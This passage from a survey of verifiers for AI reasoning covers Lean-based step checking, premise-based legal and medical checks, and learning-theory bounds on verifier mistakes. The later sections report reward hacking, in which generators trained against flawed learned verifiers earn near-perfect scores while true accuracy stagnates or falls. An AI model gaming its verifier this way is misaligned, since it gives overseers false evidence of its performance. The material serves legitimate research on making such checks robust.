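| Best of five, chosen by the reward model Skywork | 97.4% | 53.3% | 80.4% | 30.8% |
| Best of five, chosen by Safe with a newer translator and prover | 96.6% | 60.0% | 80.1% | 30.3% |
| One attempt with HERMES | 98.4% | 70.0% | 83.3% | 33.6% |

HERMES beats the alternatives on all four sets and uses four to six times fewer reasoning tokens than the best-of-five methods. The most striking gain, from 60% to 70% on AIME 2025, is the least certain because the set has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems. Each problem had a limit of 8,192 tokens, which is tight for competition mathematics, so the plain scores may understate the model's ability.

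Further tests with the older DeepSeek-V3.1 indicate where the system is weakest. On HARDMath2, with four proof attempts per step, allowing four translation attempts instead of one raised accuracy from 16.6% to 30.3%. Adding more proof attempts after that made little difference. Replacing the prover with Lean's built-in solvers lowered the AIME score from 66.7% to 50.0%. Of 100 unresolved steps that the team classified by topic, 30 were about geometry, for which Mathlib has relatively few theorems.

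Both systems turn a step into a separate theorem. This can go wrong in proofs by contradiction, where a more faithful translation can give a worse check. In the faulty proof about √2, the wrong step is 2k² = 2m², and its hypotheses are n² = 2m² and n = 2k, where n, m and k are positive whole numbers. If the translator declares them as positive whole numbers, no values satisfy the hypotheses, so every conclusion follows from them. A prover that can use the fact that √2 is irrational could then prove both the wrong step and its negation. If the translator less faithfully declares the variables as real numbers, k = 1 and m = √2 satisfy the hypotheses but not the conclusion, so the prover can refute the step.

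HERMES relies on learned components at three points. A translation model and a judge determine what Lean checks, and human reviewers found over 80% of a sample of the translations faithful. The model under test writes the final answer and selects which steps are important enough to submit, so errors in the other steps go unchecked.

### Lean as a source of training labels

Human labels for each reasoning step are expensive, and final answers are a poor substitute. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) get step labels from Lean instead and use them to train a verifier that takes only English as input.

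They start from about 17,800 theorem statements in public collections, all already written in Lean. For each statement, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5 in most cases) writes a proof that pairs every English sentence with the Lean line that carries it out. Nobody has to translate an existing proof, and a Lean error points to one particular sentence.

One of the statements says that for every exponent k of at least 2 and every bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its own divisors. This is the model's attempt, with the English shortened:

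| English | Lean | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take any bound N. | `intro N` | correct |
| 2. Try n = 1, whose only divisor is 1. | `use 1` | correct |
| 3. It remains to show that 1 exceeds N and that 1 divides the sum. | `constructor` | correct |
| 4. The first part need not hold for every N, but we try to derive it directly. | `exact absurd rfl (by decide)` | incorrect |
| 5. The sum is 1, and 1 divides 1. | `simp [Nat.divisors_one]` | incorrect |

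Lean rejects the fourth step. The labeling rule marks the first failing step and every later step as incorrect, including the fifth, which is true on its own. A teacher might put the first mistake at step 2, where the choice of n = 1 ruins the proof. Lean accepts that step because proposing a candidate is legal even when the candidate cannot work. The labels therefore measure validity rather than progress toward a proof, as in the definition of a verifier that Balcan and colleagues use.

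The model writes each proof in one attempt, without feedback from Lean. With feedback, it would repair its mistakes or give up, and the training data would lose the real errors that the verifier has to learn from. The prompt always asks for a proof, never for a deliberate mistake.

### Separating bad mathematics from bad Lean

A line of Lean can fail even when the English step beside it is sound. In a proof that 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1 whenever d divides n, the model correctly used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. But Lean rejected the line because the form in which the model cited the library theorem did not match the installed version of Mathlib.

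A second model call therefore reads the proof and Lean's error message and chooses one of four verdicts:

- The proof compiled, and the English matches the Lean.
- The first failing step contains a mathematical error, which the model assigns to one of ten classes.
- The failure is only a matter of syntax. The model may repair the Lean once without changing the mathematics, and the proof stays in only if it then compiles.
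- The item is unusable, for example because the English and the Lean describe different arguments.

This did not separate the two kinds of failure well enough. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, judge samples of the flagged steps without seeing the labels. In four of the ten classes, including "theorem misapplication", it judged 77% to 93% of the flagged steps mathematically sound, which suggests that these classes mostly described trouble with Lean. The team removed every proof whose first error fell into one of these four classes, including the one about 2^d − 1.

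Many doubtful labels remain. In each of the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, the judge model rated 13 of 30 flagged steps as sound. It disputed only one of 52 proofs labeled correct. Training on this data may make a verifier too strict, because many sound steps are labeled incorrect while few faulty proofs are labeled correct. Both figures depend on a single judge model, which could share blind spots with the Claude models that wrote the proofs.

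The final collection has 10,634 proofs, of which 4,264 are incorrect, with 152,005 step labels and no human annotation.

### How well the trained verifier reads ordinary proofs

The team trained small Qwen3 models on this data by reinforcement learning. The verifier gets a theorem and its English steps, reasons about them, labels each step, and gives an overall verdict. For a proof with an error, its reward is

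r = 0.7 × (share of correct steps labeled correct) × (share of incorrect steps labeled incorrect) + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0).

In the attempt with n = 1, steps 4 and 5 are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 5 scores 0.7 × 1 × ½ + 0.3 = 0.65. One that flags every step scores 0.3, and one that accepts every step scores 0.

For comparison, the team trained the same model in the same way on PRM800K, the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They tested both on 200 held-out proofs from their own collection (LeanPRM-Bench) and on four outside benchmarks of ordinary mathematical text. Each column uses its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a column:

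| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained on human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted only | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

Training on the Lean labels also helps on text that has no Lean version. On Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, which contain difficult proofs, the model trained on Lean labels beats the one trained on human labels by more than nine points. On ProcessBench it loses by eight points and barely improves on the untrained model. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that different labeling conventions explain most of the ProcessBench result, though they have not tested this. ProcessBench does not count a missing justification as an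 error if the solution remains valid, while their labels count any unjustified step as one.

It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to Lean. The new data consists of proofs, whereas PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with short answers. Training on proofs may help regardless of where the labels come from. The team could have separated the two effects by also training a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, but did not.

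The trained verifier is still weak in absolute terms. On IMO-GradingBench, where guessing would score 50, it reaches 66.4. Given 16 proofs of the same problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Claude Fable 5.1, a much larger model with no special training for the task, did better on all five benchmarks.

This verifier judges new proofs without Lean, so each verdict comes entirely from a learned model. Lean can make the verifier's training labels more accurate, but it cannot confirm that any single verdict is correct.

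### Checking legal and medical reasoning against premises

Tax law and medicine have no equivalent of Mathlib. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to find the premises that an argument needs and write them down. A program called a solver then checks whether the argument follows from them.

They use the following example. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document states that a child qualifies for benefits if the child is under 21 and resides with a parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and a model answers in four steps:

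| Step | Premise the system adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob, his parent. | The same statement | Question |
| 2. In 2023 he is at most 18. | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. | Common sense |
| 3. Children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. | Children under 21 who live with a parent qualify. | Document |
| 4. Charlie qualifies. | None | Earlier steps |

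A language model translates each step into a logical formula. Step 2 becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The solver, Z3, then checks whether a set of these formulas can all be true at once. A step follows from the established formulas if they cannot all be true while the step is false. It contradicts them if they and the step cannot all be true together.

If a step neither follows from nor contradicts what came before, a language model proposes premises that would support it, and the system translates these too. The system discards any premise that contradicts the established formulas, then checks the step again. A step can fail because it contradicts earlier statements, because the system found no adequate support for it, or because the system could not express it in its logic. In the tests, lack of support was the most common reason for failure.

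Small changes in a premise can change the verdict. Feng and colleagues write that their system would report a contradiction with the age premise if step 2 had put Charlie's age at "at most 15". It would not, because the premise as they state it says only that Charlie is at most 18, and a 14-year-old satisfies both claims. The solver would report "at most 15" as unsupported. To find a contradiction, it would also need a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one.

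The team tested the system on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three areas. ProofWriter consists of small artificial sets of facts and rules, LegalBench-SARA covers tax law, and BioASQ asks biomedical questions about research abstracts.

| | ProofWriter | LegalBench-SARA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers that are right | 75.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Arguments the system accepts | 45.2% | 15.2% | 25.3% |
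| Accepted arguments with a right answer | 94.1% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| Arguments it accepts if it may not add premises | 3.3% | 0.6% | 2.9% |

Acceptance is good evidence of a right answer on the artificial puzzles but only slight evidence on the biomedical questions, where it raises the rate of right answers from 81.4% to 84.3%. The system is also far from complete, accepting only about one in six of the tax-law arguments that reach the right answer. Two rival methods accept even fewer arguments, at most 15% on any of the three sets, though the tax-law arguments they accept are right more often (92% and 94%). A newer model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably translate more of the steps.

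The last row shows that, without added premises, the system could confirm fewer than one in a hundred arguments about tax law, because these arguments leave so much unstated. Almost every acceptance therefore relies on premises that a language model supplied.

The accepted arguments with wrong answers point to the same weakness. They make up 13% of accepted arguments on tax law and about 16% on the biomedical questions. Z3 confirmed that their conclusions follow from their premises, so unless the reference answer is wrong, the mistake must be in a premise or a translation.

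Feng and colleagues have another language model judge the premises. It checks whether the document supports the premises drawn from it, and whether common-sense premises are acceptable in context. On tax law, it approved 93.5% of the document premises and 83.9% of the common-sense ones. When the researchers let the original model revise its reasoning after a failed check, the share of tax arguments accepted rose from 15% to about 25%. The accepted arguments had a right answer 85.5% of the time, whether or not the feedback included the judge's opinions.

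### Mixing calculation with a model's judgment

In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) also aim to check many kinds of reasoning, but they leave some of the steps themselves to a language model. Their system rewrites a solution as a short program with four kinds of instruction. ASSUME cites a premise, COMPUTE performs a calculation, DEDUCE draws an inference, and CONCLUDE gives the result.

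In one example, a robot on a grid starts at (3, 4) facing east and has to reach a target without entering a forbidden cell. A model's plan is to move forward two cells, turn left and move forward one. The system checks this plan as follows.

1. A language model reads the problem, but not the plan, and writes down the starting facts, the background assumptions and the constraints. One assumption is that moving north increases the second coordinate.
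2. A second call translates the plan. The moves become COMPUTE instructions that take the robot to (5, 4) and then to (5, 5).
3. An ordinary program checks that each instruction uses only facts or earlier results. It redoes the calculations, and tests after each instruction that the robot is not in a forbidden cell.
4. A language model judges whatever the program cannot execute, one instruction at a time.
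5. If a check fails, the original model receives the position and type of the error and repairs the plan.

Keeping the plan out of the first step guards against biased translation. A translator that is given a plan entering a forbidden cell might omit the constraint on that cell, making the plan appear valid. Liu and colleagues' approach lacks this safeguard because GPT-4o reads the solution while writing the hypotheses.

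The system still depends on the assumptions from the first step. Many computer grids number their rows from the top, so moving north decreases the second coordinate. On such a grid the robot ends at (5, 3), and the program would confirm a calculation that puts it in the wrong cell.

The system has a few fixed patterns for inferences, such as concluding B from A and "A implies B". It also has a pattern called direct deduction, for steps that fit none of the others. This lets it represent almost any reasoning, but a direct deduction has no logical form to check, so the language model has to judge whether it is valid.

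Zhong and colleagues report that the same models are more accurate with the checks than without them on competition mathematics, robot planning and puzzles about family relationships. These tasks are more orderly than a legal dispute because they have agreed rules and a known answer.

### Disputed premises

In law and medicine, people often agree on the logic and disagree about a premise. Suppose Charlie spends most of the year at a boarding school. His claim to benefits may then depend on whether he still "resides with" Bob. Z3 cannot settle this, because it takes as given that Charlie lives with Bob. A court would look at the purpose of the statute, earlier decisions and the facts of Charlie's life, and two judges might still disagree.

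Medical arguments have the same structure. If a drug is safe for patients with healthy kidneys, and this patient's kidneys are healthy, then the drug is safe for this patient. A doctor who objects will probably question the study behind the first premise or the test behind the second. The judge model of Feng and colleagues can confirm that an abstract supports a premise, but not that the study was sound or that it applies to the patient.

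Writing the premises down still helps. Feng and colleagues argue that a reader no longer has to search for hidden assumptions and can concentrate on whether the listed ones are acceptable. A lawyer could review the three premises in Charlie's case in a minute.

But the list may be incomplete. The document in Charlie's case uses "reside", while the question uses "lives with" to describe his relation to Bob. The translator wrote both as LivesWith. The listed premises therefore omit the assumption that the two expressions mean the same thing, which would decide the boarding-school case.

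## Whether a learned verifier holds up when the model adapts to it

The three views first differ on what happens when the generator reacts to the verifier. If a verifier reports a fault at step 4, the generator will usually rewrite that step and resubmit the trace, and it may repeat this until a trace passes. Balcan and colleagues point out that the SVPAC guarantee does not cover the trace that finally passes, because it has been revised after many verdicts and may no longer resemble the training data.

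Repeated tries also filter the steps. The generator discards the wrong steps that the verifier catches, but keeps the correct steps and the wrong steps that the verifier mistakes for correct.

Suppose a generator writes a correct next step 10% of the time, and its tries are independent. The verifier accepts every correct step and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tries, it accepts all 100 correct steps and 9 of the 900 wrong ones. So 9 of the 109 accepted steps are wrong, about 8.3%, even though the verifier classified 99.1% of the tries correctly. In a trace of 20 steps, the chance that every accepted step is correct is (100/109)²⁰, or about 18%, so about 82% of completed traces contain at least one wrong step.

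With a better generator, the same verifier produces a much smaller share of faulty traces. If half of the generator's tries are correct, only about 18% of the 20-step traces contain a fault. An error rate measured on single steps is therefore a poor guide to how many finished traces are faulty unless one also knows how often the generator is wrong. To get the weak generator's faulty traces down to 5%, the verifier could accept only about one in 3,500 wrong steps.

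Independent tries are a mild case. A generator that notices which wrong steps pass can use them again.

A sound verifier holds up when the model adapts to it, because it never accepts a wrong step that the model could learn to exploit. If it rejected half of the correct steps, the generator would need about 20 tries per step instead of 10, but every finished trace would still be correct. A kernel provides this soundness for formal proofs, and TVPAC provides it for learned verifiers on most problems, if its assumptions hold.

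### Counting mistakes on arbitrary traces

In their later paper, *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues drop the assumption that traces come from a fixed distribution. Traces arrive one at a time, and anyone may choose them, including an adversary who knows exactly how the verifier works. After the verifier judges a trace, an oracle reveals the right answer, and the verifier can update.

The theory still assumes that the class H contains a perfect verifier. It bounds the total number of soundness and completeness mistakes, however long the sequence is. Balcan and colleagues also prove that, under a mild assumption, judging whole traces is exactly as hard as judging the last step of a correct prefix, so the examples here need only single steps.

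One way to learn is by majority vote. The learner keeps every candidate that has been right so far and accepts a step if most of them accept it. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong too, and the learner discards them. The perfect verifier is never discarded, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, which is nine for 1,000 candidates. Some or all of these may be soundness mistakes.

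A perfectly sound learner, like the one for axiom lists, accepts a step only if every remaining candidate does. Each of its completeness mistakes eliminates at least one candidate, so it makes at most |H| − 1 of them, or 999 for 1,000 candidates. Some classes require that many, such as a version of the earlier class in which each candidate forbids exactly one of 1,000 possible steps. The learner has to reject each step the first time it appears, because it might be the forbidden one, and an adversary can present the 999 permitted steps first.

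### A budget for soundness mistakes

Between these extremes, Balcan and colleagues allow the learner at most k soundness mistakes. Within that limit, it tries to make as few mistakes as possible in total.

For the class with one forbidden step among n, a budget of one reduces the total number of mistakes from n − 1 to 1. The learner accepts every step until the oracle marks one as wrong. This identifies the forbidden step, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

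To find the best possible total for any class, they define the soundness-completeness Littlestone (SC-Littlestone) dimension, which adapts a classic measure from online learning. It describes an adversary's plan as a tree. Each node is a step to judge, and whatever the learner answers, the adversary declares the opposite correct and follows the branch for that opposite answer. Every path through the tree must agree with at least one candidate in H, because otherwise the adversary's answers would contradict the assumption that H contains a perfect verifier.

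Here is a small tree for three candidates, which forbid step A, step B and step C respectively. The adversary asks about A, and if the learner rejects it, about B:

| Learner's answers | Soundness mistakes | Completeness mistakes | Forbidden step |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES on A | 1 | 0 | A |
| NO on A, YES on B | 1 | 1 | B |
| NO on A, NO on B | 0 | 2 | C |

For a budget k, the number of mistakes that a tree forces is the length of its shortest path with at most k soundness mistakes. With k = 0, only the last row qualifies, so this tree forces two mistakes. With k = 1, the first row also qualifies, so the tree forces only one. The SC-Littlestone dimension for budget k is the largest number of mistakes that any such tree can force.

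Balcan and colleagues prove that a learner can always achieve this number while keeping to its budget, and that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. The optimal learner compares the two mistakes it could make on a step. If it wrongly rejects the step, the candidates that accept it remain and the budget stays at k. If it wrongly accepts the step, the candidates that reject it remain and the budget drops to k − 1. It computes the dimension in both cases and gives the answer that, if wrong, would leave the easier problem. Once the budget is used up, it accepts only what all remaining candidates accept.

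For a finite class, counting the paths in such a tree gives a general limit. The paths need different candidates, so a class of n candidates can force at most m mistakes, where m is the largest number that satisfies

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k+1) ≤ n.

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. For 1,000 candidates, the limits are:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes in total |
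|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |

Larger budgets bring the limit down to nine, the same as for majority vote. Most of the benefit comes from the first allowed mistake.

This isn't true of infinite classes in general. For one class in the paper, built from subspaces of a d-dimensional space, a learner with a budget below d − 1 can be forced to reject correct steps forever. With a budget of d − 1, it can limit its total mistakes to d − 1.

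A budget allows a fixed number of soundness mistakes without penalty and forbids any more. Assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake may be more realistic, and Balcan and colleagues solve that version too. For the class with one forbidden step among n, the lowest total penalty a learner can guarantee is the smaller of the penalties for one soundness mistake and for n − 1 completeness mistakes. With 1,000 candidates, perfect soundness is therefore worthwhile only if one false acceptance is worse than 999 false rejections, which may be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a restaurant booking.

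### Where soundness costs nothing extra

For the axiom lists and puzzle moves from the earlier section, the learner can avoid soundness mistakes without increasing its worst-case total number of mistakes. With n possible statements, the closure algorithm makes at most n mistakes, all of them completeness mistakes. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer, even if it is allowed soundness mistakes, because an adversary can present the statements one by one and contradict every answer.

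*Verify to Amplify* attributes this property to intersection-closed classes generally, which is too broad. For example, a verifier for expense claims might accept any amount up to some limit, which is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000. This class is intersection-closed, because the claims that pass under both of two limits are those that pass under the lower one. But a perfectly sound learner can accept only amounts up to the highest one already approved. If the true limit is $1,000 and the claims arrive in order from $2 to $1,000, the learner wrongly rejects all 999 of them. Majority vote works like a binary search and makes at most nine mistakes. So even in an intersection-closed class, a perfectly sound learner can make far more mistakes than majority vote, at least when an adversary picks the order of the traces.

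### Making a weak generator reliable

Retrying can also help the generator. The one in the opening example has only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of writing 20 correct steps in a row, but if it can retry with a sound and reasonably complete verifier, it can finish most traces correctly. Balcan and colleagues prove a formal version of this result.

A generator is α-good on a problem if, whenever the steps so far are correct, it has at least a probability α of writing a correct next step. Several generators can work together if at least one of them meets this condition at each point. For example, one might be good at calculus, another at induction and a third at geometry. For the finished trace to solve the problem, the oracle has to accept only steps that make progress and are valid.

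The combined system works as follows.

1. Ask every generator for a candidate next step and run the verifier on each.
2. If the verifier accepts one, add it to the trace and move on to the next step.
3. If it rejects them all, ask again.
4. After (1/α) ln(NL/δ) failed rounds on the same step, rounded up, stop and output "I don't know". Here N is the number of generators, L the number of steps, and δ a small allowed chance of bad luck.

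With one generator, α = 0.1, 20 steps and δ = 0.01, the limit is 77 rounds per step. The chance that 77 tries produce no correct step is about 0.03%, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 steps is about 0.6%.

The verifier learns in the same loop, with an expert labeling its verdicts. Each mistake produces a new version of the verifier. Online learning theory bounds the number of mistakes, and therefore the number of versions. The learner tests every version on fresh problems and keeps one that rarely accepts faulty reasoning or rejects correct reasoning.

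Suppose that the online learner makes at most M_s soundness mistakes and M_c completeness mistakes, and that the user chooses a total error ε. With high probability, the finished system then outputs a wrong trace on at most a fraction

ε_s = ε × M_s / (M_s + M_c)

of problems. The bound on how often it says "I don't know" includes the completeness errors, the problems on which the generators are not α-good, and the two small terms ε_s and δ. If ε is 5% and the learner makes at most 1 soundness mistake and 70 completeness mistakes, wrong traces come to no more than about 0.07%.

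The rate of wrong outputs depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes. Every faulty trace has a first faulty step, and the system can output the trace only if the verifier makes a soundness mistake by accepting that step after a correct prefix. If the verifier rejects a correct step, the system only has to try again or answer "I don't know". A learner with M_s = 0 therefore never produces a wrong trace, as in the opening example.

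The theorem allows the generator to change its behavior in response to the verifier's verdicts on the current problem. The generator has to stay α-good only as long as those verdicts have been right. But its parameters must not change after training, so the guarantee no longer holds if a laboratory later trains the generator against the finished verifier.

Getting the labels is another obstacle. With the figures above (71 mistakes, ε = 5%, δ = 1%), the procedure needs about 11,400 training problems before the testing stage. At roughly ten tries per step and 20 steps per problem, the expert would have to check more than two million verdicts. A list of correct traces can replace the expert only where each problem has few correct traces. The paper also notes that its optimal learners may take too much computing to run.

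### Training only on a perfect verifier's record

A far more convenient method, called behavior cloning, would be to record an expert working with the generator and then train the verifier on the recordings. But the expert never makes mistakes, so the recordings never show what the generator does after a mistake.

Balcan and colleagues use an example with two pools of steps to prove that a generator's adaptation to the verifier can matter a great deal. Suppose the small pool has 100 steps, 30 of them forbidden, and the large pool has 10,000, one of them forbidden. The generator draws almost all its steps from the large pool and about 1 in 80 from the small one. But if the verifier ever rejects a correct step, the generator enters a "failure mode" and proposes the large pool's forbidden step half the time.

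From 1,000 recorded draws, a learner will see about 12 steps from the small pool and fewer than a tenth of those in the large one. It will probably never see the large pool's forbidden step, because the expert never sets off the failure mode. Now it has to decide what to do with unseen steps:

- If it rejects unseen steps from the large pool, it rejects around 90% of the correct ones, which makes it useless.
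- If it accepts them, it also accepts the forbidden one. It still has to decide about the small pool. Accepting unseen steps there lets a forbidden one through on about 0.3% of draws. Rejecting them means wrongly rejecting a correct step on about 0.8% of draws, after which the generator has an even chance of immediately proposing the forbidden step that the verifier will accept.

Being strict about the small pool therefore doesn't make the verifier sound. Its completeness mistakes lead to soundness mistakes.

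A verifier that trains on its own interactions with the generator avoids this problem. After the verifier first rejects a correct step, the generator soon proposes the forbidden step, the expert labels it, and the verifier rejects it from then on. This takes one soundness mistake, and the verifier can be strict about the small pool. In general, with n steps in the small pool and m training problems, interactive training reduces the soundness error to the order of 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Behavior cloning either leaves the error at the order of n/m or makes the verifier reject a constant share of correct steps.

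The proof shows only that such a generator can exist. The generator it uses is contrived, because how it fails depends on a step that nobody has revealed to it. Earlier work on imitation learning found that, under suitable assumptions, cloning can match interactive training when all errors count the same. The gap between the two appears here because the theory counts soundness and completeness mistakes separately. But language models do respond to rejection, and a verifier trained only on an expert's record has no data on how they respond to a wrong rejection.

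### Generators trained against learned verifiers

Besides retrying, laboratories routinely train the generator with the verifier's scores as rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the characteristic failure as over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while the quality of the output eventually falls. This happens because training relies too heavily on an imperfect signal, unlike over-fitting, where the training data are too narrow. Researchers call it reward hacking when a generator earns reward by exploiting the verifier's errors.

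In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using only the scores of open process reward models. The generator reached average rewards above 0.9 out of 1 but solved fewer than 4% of the problems correctly. The researchers attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to style rather than better reasoning.

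The low accuracy is unsurprising, since a model of this size can solve few AIME problems, and Tiwari and colleagues describe the accuracy as stagnant rather than falling. The reward matters more, because a user who saw only the verifier's scores would have concluded that the generator had nearly mastered the competition.

Laboratories more often combine a process reward model with a check of the final answer, which does less damage. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used the process reward model only when every sampled answer to a problem was wrong. Even so, training with a verifier that had learned from step labels lowered the generator's average score on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with three other learned verifiers gave worse results than training on final answers alone. Only the method the paper proposes clearly improved on training with final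 answers alone.

Accuracy on a fixed test set turns out to be a poor guide to how a verifier will fare. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers that compare a generator's final answer with a known solution. This is an easier task than judging steps. Their baseline was a set of hand-written rules, which almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones because of differences in format. They then added a language model to give a second opinion on the answers that the rules rejected. After training a 7-billion-parameter generator with each verifier, they measured its average score on several mathematics benchmarks:

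| Verifier used in training | Generator's best average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Rules and an off-the-shelf model | 57.3 |
| Rules and the same model after extra training as a verifier | 55.6 |

The extra training improved the verifier on fixed examples. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%, and it recognized 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%. But the generator learned to exploit the verifier, and most of the advantage over the rules disappeared. The table shows only the best point of each run, so it leaves out what happened after the hacking began.

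Huang and colleagues also found that verifiers that write out their reasoning were easier to fool than those that output a verdict directly. One verifier of the direct kind showed no signs of being hacked during a full training run. These results raise doubts about the trend toward verifiers that write critiques, although critiquing a proof is a different task from comparing two answers.

The rules are close to the sound but incomplete verifier that theorists describe. The generator scored about two points lower with them than with the best alternative, but it had almost nothing to exploit.

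### A measured gap between score and truth

In most of these experiments, nobody knows the correct reward for each piece of reasoning, so researchers infer hacking from test scores or another model's judgment. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where a program can compute the correct reward. A simple rule-based policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target of the action. A language model then explains the decision by citing features. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features were responsible for the decision and score the explanation.

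They trained a model with 4 billion parameters against this exact verifier and against deliberately flawed versions of it. The true score was 0.731 at the start:

| Verifier used in training | Score it reported at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (two runs) | Same as the true score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
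| Checks only that the explanation omits no important feature | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third verifiers overlook irrelevant features, and the model responded by citing more of them. Both verifiers score explanations too generously, which makes them the counterpart of unsound ones. The last verifier failed differently, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps.

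Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. In the original runs, this rate predicted the harm well. At the same rate, a verifier that was too generous did 2.3 times as much harm as one that was too strict, which fits the theory's emphasis on soundness. In repeat runs, the generous verifier that checks only for sufficiency did harm in all ten cases, clearly beyond chance in seven, but the size of the harm varied and the team could not explain why. They also cite an experiment with random errors on grade-school problems in which false rejections did more harm than false acceptances.

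It is uncertain how far this carries over to learned verifiers, because the flawed verifiers were mostly hand-made. One version used a language model, and training against it did no harm, but that model only had to identify which features an explanation cited. The exact program still did the scoring.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) gives some reason for optimism. It trains a process reward model whose step scores are tied to the probability of reaching the right answer. Generators trained on it without access to correct answers did better on most of six benchmarks than those trained on rival reward models, and the paper reports that the reward model resisted hacking. But it may have held up only because the generators didn't find its weak points, and a longer training run or a stronger generator might.

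### Retraining the verifier on new traces

Defenders of learned verifiers can reply that if the generator finds a weakness, people can label its new traces and retrain the verifier. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that training against a verifier changes the data the verifier later receives, so it needs fresh data in any case.

Online learning theory supports this reply, because its mistake bounds hold for any sequence of traces, including those from a generator that is retrained every night. Each corrected mistake eliminates candidate verifiers, so a finite class allows only a finite number of mistakes. The bound doesn't limit when mistakes occur, so a verifier may go a year without one and then make one when the generator produces a new kind of trace. The argument also assumes that the class contains a perfect verifier and that an oracle keeps correcting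 the mistakes.

The verifier's mistakes are hard to find because a wrongly accepted step looks like a correctly accepted one until somebody checks it. In the opening example, 8.3% of accepted steps are wrong, so an expert has to read about 1,200 accepted steps to find 100 false acceptances. Suppose each round of retraining halves the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong steps, and the generator stays the same. After five rounds, only about 5% of the 20-step traces contain a fault, and the expert has to read more than 35,000 accepted steps to find another 100 false acceptances. If the generator also learns between rounds, it may find new weaknesses faster than the expert can find the old ones.

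The experiments test the reply only indirectly. Huang and colleagues' verifier became easier to exploit after extra training, but that training used a fixed set of labeled examples, not traces from a generator that was exploiting the verifier. The result shows that more training does not automatically protect a verifier, but it is not evidence against retraining on traces from such a generator.

PRIME comes closer, since it updates the reward model together with the generator. *Linking Process to Outcome* points out that this update relies on known correct answers, which give the verifier a correction that the generator cannot influence. Such answers exist for competition problems but not for most proofs or medical arguments, and they cannot expose a bad step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

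DeepSeekMath-V2 retrained its verifier on proofs from an improving generator, and its contest results suggest that this worked well enough for olympiad problems. But in the last rounds, the verifier's training labels came from the system's own models, so the next verifier learns to accept any kind of error that those models miss.

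## How often learned verifiers are wrong on real proofs

A verifier can be wrong even if no generator adapts to it. The three views also differ on how much this matters, which depends on how often verifiers misjudge proofs written by strong models. Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things as a mistake.

### What counts as a mistake

Take the faulty proof about √2, where step 4 contains a wrong equation and steps 5 and 6 build on it. Suppose that a verifier accepts every step except step 5. Its score depends on the task:

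| Task | Right answer | Verifier's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole proof | Faulty | Faulty | Right |
| Name the first faulty step | Step 4 | Step 5 | Wrong |
| Label every step | 4, 5 and 6 are faulty | Only 5 is faulty | Two mistakes in six |

Some tests also have the verifier award marks, as an olympiad grader would, and compare them with an expert's marks.

A single accuracy figure can mislead, because a verifier that accepts everything scores well whenever most of the proofs are correct. Researchers therefore measure the share a of correct items that the verifier accepts and the share r of faulty items that it rejects. Two common ways to combine these are

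balanced accuracy = (a + r) / 2, and balanced F1 = 2ar / (a + r).

A verifier that accepts everything has a = 1 and r = 0, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its balanced F1 is 0. Balanced F1 is lower than balanced accuracy when a verifier does well on only correct proofs or only incorrect ones.

### Why the base rate matters

The chance that an accepted proof is correct also depends on how often the generator is right, as it does for single steps. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 proofs, 100 of them correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 5% of the faulty ones. The verifier then accepts 90 correct proofs and 45 faulty ones, so a third of the accepted proofs are faulty.

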